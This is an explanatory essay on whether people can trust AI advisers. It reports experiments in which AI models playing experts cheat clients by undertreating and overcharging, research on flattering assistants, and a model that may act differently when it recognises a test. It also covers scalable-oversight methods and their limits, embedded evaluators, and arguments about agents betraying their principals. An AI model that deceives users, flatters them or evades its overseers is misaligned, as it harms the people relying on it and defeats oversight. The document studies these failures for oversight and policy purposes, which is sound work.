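Erlei and Meub came closer to testing loyalty. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play every role in the credence-goods game, and told some experts to maximise their own earnings, some to care only about fairness and some to maximise the combined earnings of expert and client. They gave other experts no goal.

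The first 600 markets lasted one round. Without rules, experts with no stated goal and experts whose goal was their own earnings both planned to give everyone the minor treatment and charge the higher price. Clients avoided both and went only to experts maximising combined earnings, who typically charged the treatments' cost to them, 2 and 6. Under liability, every client came.

When the game lasted 16 rounds, experts cut their prices and most clients entered the market. The table compares these markets with the 2011 experiment on Austrian students. In all of them, experts competed without rules and clients couldn't recognise an expert from earlier rounds.

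| Experts | Major problems undertreated | Minor problems overcharged | Client's average earnings | Expert's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 73% | 79% | 1.21 | 2.36 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | Nearly 100% | 62% | 1.61 | 2.04 |
| GPT-5.1, own earnings | 100% | 99% | 2.50 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 4% | 5.55 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.1, combined earnings | 6% | 7% | 6.23 | −0.82 |

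A one-sentence instruction cut undertreatment from 100 per cent to almost zero. Apart from liability, which made undertreatment impossible, no rule or reputation system affected the human players nearly as much. But the honest agents on average earned nothing or lost money, so a business would have little reason to give its model that instruction unless it could charge more.

Clients of the selfish agents earned more than clients of human sellers, even though the agents left almost every major problem unsolved, because competition had pushed the average price down from 5.35 to 3.95. A low price makes up for a failed treatment in the game, but it would not compensate a patient for an untreated tumour.

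Letting clients recognise experts did little good. Among experts with no stated goal, undertreatment fell to 87 per cent but overcharging rose to 100 per cent. With selfish experts, clients' average earnings fell from 2.50 to 0.87, below the 1.6 they could have had by staying out. The GPT-5.1 clients kept going back to experts who had cheated them, as long as the price was low. Verifiability didn't help much either, because these clients looked at the price and ignored the markup. The clients' agents were easy to fool in this experiment, although some people hope that everyone will soon have an AI agent to deal with other people's agents.

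### How far to trust the GPT-5.1 result

The behaviour of the experts with no stated goal is the most worrying result, because it suggests that the model cheats by default. This result also depends most on how the researchers described the task. They called the expert "Player A" and the client "Player B", asked the model to find a strategy for playing the game, and reminded experts without liability that they had no legal obligation to solve the client's problem. A model might reasonably treat this as a game like poker, where bluffing is fair, and might behave quite differently if a worried patient asked it about a lump.

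The experiment involved no real money and tested only GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025 that OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones. The comparison with humans isn't exact, because the students earned 1.6 when they attracted no clients, while the GPT-5.1 experts earned nothing. The effect of the instructions is much more convincing, because the researchers changed only one sentence.

### When the model works for a person

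In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) had real people play the game for small sums of real money. About 300 Americans played experts and another 300 played clients, for one round under each rule. The human experts were much more honest than the Austrian students. They planned to overcharge only 15 to 20 per cent of the time, though about 30 per cent of them planned to cheat at least one client.

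Erlei then replaced the human experts with Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and told it to maximise the earnings of the person it was playing for and that real clients would gain or lose money. Without rules, it undertreated and overcharged them anyway. Only 44 to 50 per cent of clients were willing to approach it, compared with 66 per cent for human experts. Under liability, clients were about equally willing to approach either.

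Without rules, a group of four clients earned a total of 7.4 with human experts and at most 3.6 with the model. The total for those in the expert role rose from 3.2 with humans to at least 5.2 with the model. A business could therefore gain from using such a model while its clients did worse.

One version of the model was given data on how 300 human clients chose between experts. Under verifiability, it set equal markups, with prices of 4 and 8, and attracted about two thirds of clients, as many as human experts did. Its strategy was to give all of them the minor treatment, although honest treatment would have earned just as much. This violates an assumption of Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, that an expert who earns the same from either treatment will be honest.

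### Does it help to disclose the model's goal?

In another part of the study, human experts could make their own decisions or hand them to Claude. A large majority handed them over, and even more did so when they could choose the model's goal. Slightly more than half of these experts chose a goal that took the client's earnings into account. Erlei then varied whether clients could see the goal. The table shows the results without rules.

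| Model's goal | Clients who approached an expert | Client's average earnings | Expert's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert, disclosed | 80% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert, hidden | 66% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always selfish, disclosed | 56% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always selfish, hidden | 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When experts could choose the model's goal, disclosing that goal cut the share of clients who picked a selfish model from 53 to 11 per cent. The share who picked a model that maximised combined earnings rose from 20 to 58 per cent. But experts earned most when every model was selfish and clients didn't know it, so companies may resist disclosure.

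This is a much better result than most experiments on disclosing commissions have produced. A client who learns of a commission still has to guess how much it biases the advice. Here the client could tell from the goal roughly what the expert would do, and the experimenter made sure the disclosed goal was the expert's actual one. A company could publish an admirable goal and train its model on something else. The experts also didn't know that clients might see the goal, so they had no reason to choose one to impress them.

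Even an accurately stated goal can sound better for clients than it is. In Erlei's simulations under liability, models told to maximise combined earnings overcharged 92 per cent of the time. Overcharging doesn't change the total, so this goal gave the models no reason to charge the honest price, which a loyal adviser would have charged.

### Who pays for the advice?

Automated investment services, or robo-advisers, usually charge a percentage of the client's savings instead of earning commissions. This removes one conflict of interest, but others can remain. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) points out that a service may favour its owner's funds, share revenue with affiliated companies, or earn money from how it routes clients' trades.

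The broker Charles Schwab offered a robo-adviser that charged no advisory fee but kept part of each portfolio in cash. Schwab's bank lent out the cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. According to the SEC, Schwab didn't tell clients that its own analysis showed the cash would lower their returns under most market conditions. In 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries paid $187 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying them.

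Suppose a client has $50,000 with such a service, which keeps 10 per cent in cash. If the bank earns 2 percentage points more on the cash than it pays her, she gives up $100 a year for advice that seems free. She can't discover this by asking the robo-adviser twice or comparing its advice to her with its advice to another client, because the software applies the firm's formula consistently.

Chatbots can have similar conflicts of interest. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, warns that a chatbot could put an advertiser's interests ahead of the user's without the user knowing. In a 2024 experiment with 179 people, Brian Jay Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked product advertisements into its answers. Users had trouble noticing the advertisements and rated the answers higher when the advertisements were unlabelled. Once they learned of the advertisements, they found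 the practice manipulative. The experiment shows that people can miss advertising in a chatbot's answers, but it does not show how often commercial chatbots include it.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It promised to label them and to keep them from influencing the answers. Users can see whether an advertisement is labeled, but they cannot check whether it influenced an answer.

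### Advice that pleases

An assistant can also give bad advice because people like hearing it. Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. Someone who can't tell whether medical advice is correct can still tell whether it sounds friendly and confident and agrees with them, so their ratings may reward those qualities instead of correctness. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) cites research that found that assistants trained this way systematically flatter users.

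Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted that model more and were keener to use it again. Earlier that year, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, and admitted it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

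The Johannesburg doctors behaved similarly, giving every patient with a cough something to take home. In both cases, client satisfaction is a poor measure of the quality of advice, and a company that competes for satisfied users may make the problem worse.

### Who should owe the user loyalty?

The obvious candidates for responsibility are the AI system, the company that developed it and the business that offers it to the public. American agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, rules out the system because it treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. Punishing a program would also achieve little, since it has no savings or licence to lose.

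Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that agency law is still useful because AI agents raise familiar agency problems, such as hidden information, wide discretion and doubtful loyalty. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things online within a few months. The user doesn't say which methods are off limits, when the agent should ask permission or whether it may delegate work to other agents. With a human agent, the user could offer a share of the profits, monitor the work and sue if things went wrong. Kolt doubts that these remedies will work well on software that acts very fast, on a huge scale and for reasons people can't interpret.

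Lange argues that the duty belongs to whichever company controls the system. Its choices affect important interests of its users, who can't protect themselves and come to rely on it. By designing an assistant that presents itself as on the user's side, the company has in effect promised to act in the user's interest, even if it denies this in the small print. Lange concludes that the company owes users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and that it can breach these duties even if nobody is harmed.

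If several companies share control, they share the duties. Suppose a bank builds a savings assistant on a model from an AI laboratory. The bank is disloyal if it instructs the assistant to favour its own funds, and the laboratory is disloyal if it trains the model to keep people chatting for as long as possible. Lange leaves open who would be responsible for a model that users download and run themselves.

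This answer seems the most sensible because it puts the duty on those who can change the system and pay damages. It also fits Erlei and Meub's finding that instructions matter a great deal, since the companies write most of them.

### Objections to a duty of loyalty

Erickson considers three objections to holding chatbots to a fiduciary standard. One is that a chatbot is a tool, and people don't expect loyalty from tools. Erickson replies that tools such as hammers don't present themselves as advisers, and that the company would owe the duty in any case.

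Another objection is that a duty of loyalty would be impractical. Erickson answers that law firms and medical practices manage it. But they can turn clients away and usually stick to one field, while a chatbot may have to discuss a divorce, a rash and a pension, and loyalty means different things in each. For example, Asscher and Musolesi (2026) note in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* that legal ethics allow some partisanship on a client's behalf.

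The remaining objection is that a loyal chatbot might be paternalistic, for example by refusing to say which vape is best because vaping is unhealthy. Erickson would have it warn the user and then answer, and refuse only in extreme cases. This is reasonable, though companies and courts would still have to decide which cases are extreme.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a harder problem in 2019, when they criticised a similar proposal for social media companies. Directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and what is best for shareholders may be bad for users. A law could put users first, but a company that depends on advertising revenue would then have to change its business. Erickson suggests that companies could eliminate a conflict of interest, disclose it or have the chatbot decline to answer. Evidence from human advisers suggests that disclosure alone would be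 the weakest of these options.

Loyalty also wouldn't correct honest mistakes. A model that has learned from its training data that expensive funds are best will recommend them however loyal its maker is, just as the Canadian advisers recommended the same kind of funds they bought for themselves.

### Licences and lawsuits for machines

Haupt asked in 2019 how the law on professional advice should apply when AI gives or shapes the advice. Licensing would suit AI in one respect, because a thorough test of one model covers every copy of it, whereas a medical board has to examine every doctor separately. But a company can change its model overnight, so a licence would have to expire with each major update or cover the company's own testing. An exam also mainly tests what the candidate knows, and GPT-5.1 undertreated its clients after answering all of Erlei and Meub's comprehension questions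 correctly.

In malpractice cases, courts usually compare a doctor with a competent colleague. By that standard, Microsoft's system could make three times as many mistakes on the complex cases as it does now and still do better than the physicians. Comparing it with other AI systems would be stricter, but would excuse any mistake they all make.

Existing law covers parts of the problem. Doctors and lawyers who rely on AI generally remain responsible for the advice they give. Robo-advisory firms registered under the Investment Advisers Act owe their clients a fiduciary duty, as SEC staff confirmed in 2017. The law is less clear about general chatbots. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that the Act doesn't cover newsletters that give every subscriber the same impersonal advice, but a chatbot that knows a user's age, savings and debts looks much more like an adviser. According to Erickson, chatbots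 currently have no fiduciary duty to their users.

Some American states have started by regulating who may act as a professional. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in 2025, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. California bars AI products from suggesting that their health advice comes from a licensed person. Neither law requires a chatbot that answers ordinary medical questions to give competent advice or put the user's interests first.

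Injured users can also try to sue the maker of a defective product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a 14-year-old user, but the parties later agreed to settle. In the European Union, a revised directive makes companies liable for defective software, including AI, that they put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims won't have to prove the company was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a saver whose AI adviser put her in an overpriced fund.

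## Who could check an adviser more expert than any human?

No human could check such an adviser the way one surgeon checks another, because no human would have comparable skill. Partial substitutes exist. Computers can check some mathematical proofs almost perfectly. Other AI systems can point out mistakes, though they may make the same ones. Results can expose bad advice when they come quickly and many people have followed the advice. Outside evaluators can inspect the company that built the adviser, but so far they haven't concentrated on the quality of the adviser's advice.

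Human colleagues need comparable skill to check an expert's work, but they also need to see the evidence, be independent and have a reason to speak up. Anything that replaces them as a check on an AI adviser has to meet those last three conditions too.

### Is checking easier than producing?

A checker may not need to be as expert as the adviser. The nurses and billing specialists who reviewed hospital stays for Medicare couldn't have treated the patients, but they found unnecessary stays.

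Jan Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, argued that evaluating is easier than producing in most fields. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play. A programmer may never find a bug alone, but can confirm it once shown the faulty line and an input that triggers it. Leike acknowledged exceptions, for example in cryptography, and doubted that anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good.

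Another of Leike's examples is that choosing a smartphone is much easier than building one. That is true, but people can judge a phone by using it. Expert advice is a credence good, meaning that clients often can't judge its quality even after they have used it, so the ability to choose a good phone is little evidence that people could check a superhuman doctor.

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether people could evaluate AI systems' work on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want. He was fairly optimistic about work that people can test by experiment or formal proof, because humanity has a good record of evaluating normal science. He was more worried about conceptual work, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. Researchers still disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

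Much professional advice also involves conceptual questions that experiments can't settle. A trial can show whether an operation lengthens lives, but not whether a 90-year-old should spend one of her last healthy years recovering from it.

Carlsmith also distinguished judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory may still trust it because competent professors wrote it. People often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do the job well, but such evidence is harder to get for an AI system. People need to know more about how a company made its AI adviser when they are less able to judge the advice itself.

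### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the best solution. Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, lets mathematicians write a proof so that a computer can check every step, however clever or dishonest the proof's author is. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents it as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result. Only a small part of Lean, a program called the kernel, has to be right, and de Moura (2026) says in *Lean* that other programs can check the same proofs independently.

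People using proof-checking software don't need to understand the whole argument. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze, who still had doubts about one of his own proofs, challenged others to check it in Lean. Johan Commelin led a team that verified the proof with only minor corrections, though they didn't fully understand it.

If a proof is written only in ordinary mathematical language, readers have to check it themselves or wait for somebody to translate it into Lean. Translation is getting easier. Anthropic's Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own.

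A checked proof can still prove the wrong thing. Suppose a customer wants software that sorts a list of names, and the supplier proves that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name also meets that requirement, because an empty list is in order. Somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means what the customer wanted. This matters for AI because the model may write the statement as well as the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system that translates a problem from ordinary language into the formal language Lean before proving it, and a separate program checks the proof's steps.

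The check also covers only a proof's logic, not whether it credits earlier work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean certificate, for about $2,000 in total computing costs (The Next Web, *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*). Two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in the proofs, according to Vidmar's *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (2026).

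Medical, legal and policy advice seldom has a form that Lean could check. Suppose an AI adviser recommends back surgery because it relieves pain in 70 per cent of similar patients, compared with 60 per cent for physiotherapy, and the patient thinks the difference is worth the risks. A computer could confirm that the recommendation follows from those figures, but not that the 70 per cent is correct or that this patient resembles the ones in the trials. If surgery actually relieves pain in only 58 per cent of similar patients, the advice is bad even though the reasoning is valid.

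In law, the uncertain step may be predicting whether a jury will believe a witness, and in economic policy, predicting how people will respond to a tax. Computers can check the more mechanical parts, such as whether a drug dose is within the limit or a tax calculation follows the rules, but human experts could already check most of these.

### Using one AI system to check another

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge unaided. Most of these methods use AI to help with the judging.

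These methods are hard to test mainly because somebody has to know the right answer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed using tasks on which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI fail. The non-specialists work with the AI, and their answers are graded against the specialists' answers. In a first trial, people who used an unreliable chatbot to help answer exam questions and questions about long texts did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people alone.

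Another approach, which Leike described, is to plant a subtle mistake in a real answer and test whether people find it more often with help. William Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people checking summaries noticed about 50 per cent more flaws when they could read criticisms written by a model. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that a model may simply recognise tampering, which won't help with the mistakes that advisers make naturally.

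An AI critic can also invent faults. Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise computer code, and it found more bugs than paid human reviewers did. But it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these false problems than the model did alone. A patient would find an invented fault hard to dismiss, because she can't test her treatment plan the way a programmer can run code.

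Debate is meant to deal with this by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's false claims. Another member of Leike's audience similarly found physicists' claims about quantum gravity easier to assess when two physicists argued with each other.

In the best-known experiments, the judge had to answer a question about a long story that only the debaters could read. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations from the story. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, and compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In the study by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters were AIs, and judges who saw a debate were compared with judges who had no help.

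| Experiment | Judges | Correct without debate | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Humans | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Humans | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker AI models | 48% | 76% |

These are large improvements, but the judges lacked information more than skill. They could have answered most of the questions themselves if they had been allowed to read the story. A patient, by contrast, lacks the skill to interpret her medical record even after reading all of it.

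Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate between AI advisers, with weak AI models as judges. Judges did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser on every type of task. They also did better with a debate than on their own when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when everybody had the same information, as in mathematics and logic questions. A superhuman adviser would be closer to the second case, so the evidence for debate is weakest for the advisers that people would most need help checking.

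A large gap in ability makes an adviser harder to check. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) had weaker models oversee stronger ones in several games and estimated how often the overseers would succeed at a gap of 400 Elo points. A chess player with that advantage would expect to score about 91 per cent of the points. The overseers' estimated success rate was about 52 per cent in debate and 14 per cent in Mafia, a party game about spotting liars.

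Leike's longer-term idea is for people to supervise an assistant on tasks they can judge, use it to judge somewhat harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and so on. Leike said the core open problem was knowing when to trust the assistant. If an assistant that is reliable on routine heart disease gives a confident opinion about a rare heart defect, the person using it may not know that the question is too hard for it.

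All these experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Today's models are better critics, but they also give advice that is harder to criticise, so the old success rates are a poor guide to current ones.

### Two models, one mistake

A second AI system is useful as a check only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. In one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models that chose at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger, more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

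Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Together, these findings are bad for oversight, because the models skilled enough to check a superhuman adviser may be the ones most likely to share its mistakes.

Suppose 1,000 patients ask an AI adviser whether they need an operation, and it is wrong about 100 of them. A second model checks every case and is also wrong about 100. The first column below assumes the two models' mistakes are independent, and the second assumes they share half of their mistakes.

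| | Unrelated mistakes | Half shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| They disagree | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Chance that advice they agree on is wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

If two AI models each give bad advice 10 per cent of the time, a patient who consults both is less likely to be misled when they agree. The chance that the advice is bad falls to about 1 per cent if the models' mistakes are unrelated, but it is still almost 6 per cent if they share half of their mistakes.

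The second column also looks better to anyone who doesn't know the right answers. The models agree on 900 patients instead of 820, and a company could present that as evidence of reliability. When the models disagree, the patient learns only that one of them is wrong, and in this example each is equally likely to be wrong.

An AI checker can meet the other conditions if someone arranges it. It can see all the evidence the adviser saw, and a developer can reward it for finding faults, much as Medicare paid its auditors. Independence is more doubtful, since the company that sells the advice may also choose or train the checker. Buying the checker from a rival removes some of the conflict of interest, but not the mistakes that both models learned from the same textbooks.

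### Waiting for the results

Outcomes can reveal a mistake that every expert shares. The randomised trial of heart drugs revealed one, and its researchers didn't need to understand hearts better than other cardiologists to find it.

AI advisers are well suited to such trials in one respect, because a single model can advise millions of people. Suppose researchers want to know whether following the model's advice lowers a disease's death rate from 5 to 4 per cent. By the usual standards, they would need about 6,700 patients in each group. One doctor might never see that many patients with the disease, but researchers could find them quickly among the users of a popular medical chatbot.

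A random comparison also partly shows what would have happened without the advice, which no one can otherwise see. If a model recommends too much surgery, the patients who follow it will on average do no better than those who don't, despite having more operations. The researchers will then know that many of the operations were unnecessary, though no patient will find out whether hers was.

Judging an adviser by results doesn't work when the results are slow. A 45-year-old who asks an AI how to invest for retirement will learn how things turned out in 20 years, and by then the company will have replaced the model many times. Researchers could use a quicker measure, but it may mislead. Some drugs improved heart patients' ECGs but killed some of the patients, and a pension adviser judged on one year's returns may look good because it took large risks in a rising market.

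Researchers can also test a model on old cases whose results they already know. This is fast, but the model may have read about the results in training. Old records also show only the results of the treatment the patient received, so they can't directly show what different advice would have led to.

Some decisions happen only once. A government that asks an AI whether to rescue a failing bank can't rescue it in half of the country and let it fail in the other half. If the economy then does badly, defenders of the advice can say that the alternative would have been worse, and nobody can prove them wrong.

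### Evaluators inside the companies

People who can't judge the advice can still examine how a company trains and tests the adviser. Outsiders used to rely mainly on testing the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because serious problems can arise while the company is still developing a model or using it internally. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

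METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has gained more access over time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was done under non-disclosure agreements and didn't count as an audit. Anthropic could still veto publication of a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing.

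In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for METR. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

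OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table shows the terms for three of the arrangements.

| Evaluator | Access | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Non-public information | Its conclusions, and whether redactions affected them |
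| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; what employees told it only if OpenAI confirms this or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information | A report on released models only |

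Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe Apollo's terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full, unredacted report. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work.

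OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Paterson's case shows why such conversations matter, since the outside surgeon who watched him operate didn't know about his colleagues' earlier complaints.

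### How independent are they?

Some of the evaluators have avoided the plainest form of issuer-pays, in which the company being evaluated pays the evaluator directly. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and workspace. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

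AI companies decide which outside evaluators get access, even when the evaluators are unpaid. OpenAI, for example, must approve each member of Transluce's team. In Gujarat, pollution auditors began reporting truthfully after factories lost the power to choose them, but no AI company has given up the power to choose its evaluators.

The first big report under Anthropic's new terms shows what such access can achieve. METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July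 models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR would be unlikely to have published that view if it only wanted to please Anthropic.

But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, and METR was free to describe what was missing, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, much as investors have to trust the inspectors who check auditors.

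These evaluators mostly study whether models deceive people or undermine the company's safeguards, and how fast AI is improving. Nobody has asked them whether a chatbot gives good advice about pensions or cancer, and they would need other experts to find out.

They could, however, check whether the adviser is meant to be loyal. In Erlei's experiment, clients could rely on the model's stated goal because the experimenter guaranteed it. An evaluator with access to a company's instructions and training records could give real users a similar guarantee. The evaluator would need some technical skill, but no superhuman knowledge of investment, to find out that a bank rewarded its model for recommending the bank's own funds. This check wouldn't reveal honest mistakes, and a model may not learn the goal its developers intended.

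A second team could also repeat a sample of the first team's tests, as in the Gujarat back-checks. This should take less time than repeating a company's audit, because rerunning a test on the same version of a model may take only hours. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. A back-check would require the AI company to keep the tested version available and give access to a team it hadn't chosen.

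## Does the record of the professions justify trusting superhuman AI advisers?

The record of the professions only partly justifies trusting superhuman AI advisers. People who can't judge their doctors and lawyers still gain a great deal from them, so they could well gain from such advisers too, at least on limited tasks where somebody would notice bad results. But other human experts are a large part of what keeps professionals competent and honest, and no human could play that role for an adviser more expert than everyone.

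The hopeful argument has four premises:

1. People gain from relying on experts who know far more than they do.
2. Experts take only a modest part of that gain by exploiting their clients' ignorance.
3. That part doesn't get larger as experts get cleverer.
4. Whatever limits exploitation by human experts will also limit it for AI advisers.

The premise that people gain from experts today is hard to deny, though a century ago American mothers did worse with doctors than with trained midwives. The other premises need more argument.

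### The rich child's advisers

The economist Robin Hanson defended the optimistic view in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He was answering Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who feared a world in which AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure. In one of Christiano's examples, advisers manipulate investors into thinking their money has had an impact.

Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old who has inherited a fortune or a kingdom and needs agents to manage it. He doubts that a cleverer agent would leave her worse off, and suspects she would be better off. Agents can earn an agency rent, which is a gain beyond ordinary pay that they get because the person they work for can't fully observe or check their work. Hanson finds it plausible that these rents, and that person's other losses, grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work.

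Suppose an adviser creates $10,000 of value and the client loses $2,000 of it this way. If a better adviser creates $100,000 and the client loses the same share, she keeps $80,000 instead of $8,000. She would be worse off with the better adviser only if her losses rose above $92,000. Hanson knows of nothing in the economic literature that predicts this. The agents in its models are usually perfectly rational already, and the rents are typically modest. So he thinks anyone who expects a disaster has to explain why AI is so different.

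Many of the measured losses are modest, such as the one percentage point a year that reformers blame on conflicted financial advice. But theory can predict larger ones. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's game, rational experts destroy half of the possible gain unless clients can verify which service they received or hold the expert liable, so the optimistic argument depends heavily on clients having some protection of this kind.

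Hanson's claim that cleverer agents cause no extra trouble also assumes all else is equal, which may not be true. He says agency problems get worse when agents can hide more of what they know and do, are harder to replace, or can coordinate more easily. A superhuman adviser could be worse than a human one in all three ways.

### What the economic models leave out

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the literature and asked economists whether it supported Hanson. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do and is unsure only about what he did. The car owner in the credence-goods game, for example, knows that a mechanic may overcharge him. A superhuman adviser might do something its client has never thought of, and a model that rules this out can't show how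 likely it is.

Carlier and Davidson concluded that the existing models provide little evidence about AI either way, which is a weaker claim than that Hanson is wrong. Hanson replied that people can make the same complaint about any theory, and that real clients are often unaware of what their agents can do. The field evidence on professionals supports him here, because it doesn't depend on the models. Doctors in Changsha switched from drugs to surgery without their patients knowing why, which caused real but limited harm.

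The models also usually assume that courts enforce contracts. In *And the AI would have got away with it too if* (2019), Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson's example of a royal child with real child kings. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector took the throne as Richard III, and Edward was probably murdered soon afterwards. The ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that Hanson's evidence comes from places where institutions punish the worst betrayals, and that nobody can count on institutions to punish powerful AI.

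A reader objected that Armstrong had picked out the child kings who were overthrown. Advisers have also deposed plenty of adult rulers, so the useful question is whether children lost their thrones more often, and nobody in the discussion counted. The examples show that a trusted agent can take everything, but not that a wider gap in understanding makes this more likely.

Carlier and Davidson thought people would stop using AI if they couldn't enforce agreements with it. The record of the professions makes this doubtful. Few patients injured by negligence file a claim, and patients keep going to hospital, because people don't abandon an adviser over harm they can't see. Another reader thought contracts were the wrong comparison, since developers will set an AI system's aims directly by programming and training it. In that case the client has no contract to enforce and depends on the training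 having worked.

Agency rents also don't include what an agent does after the job. For example, a bodyguard who earns a normal wage for ten years and then shoots the king has collected no unusual rent.

### When is an imperfect adviser good enough?

People often hire advisers whose interests differ from theirs, and this can be sensible. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sets out when it is, weighing an agent's accuracy against how far its aims differ from the client's. It also considers the agent's "reach", the options the agent has that the client lacks.

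In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to cost her $400 or to pay her $25, $100 or $225. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so on her own she leaves it shut. Bob can find out one of the amounts that isn't in the box before deciding for her. But he weighs each amount by its square root, so he worries less about the $400 loss than she would like.

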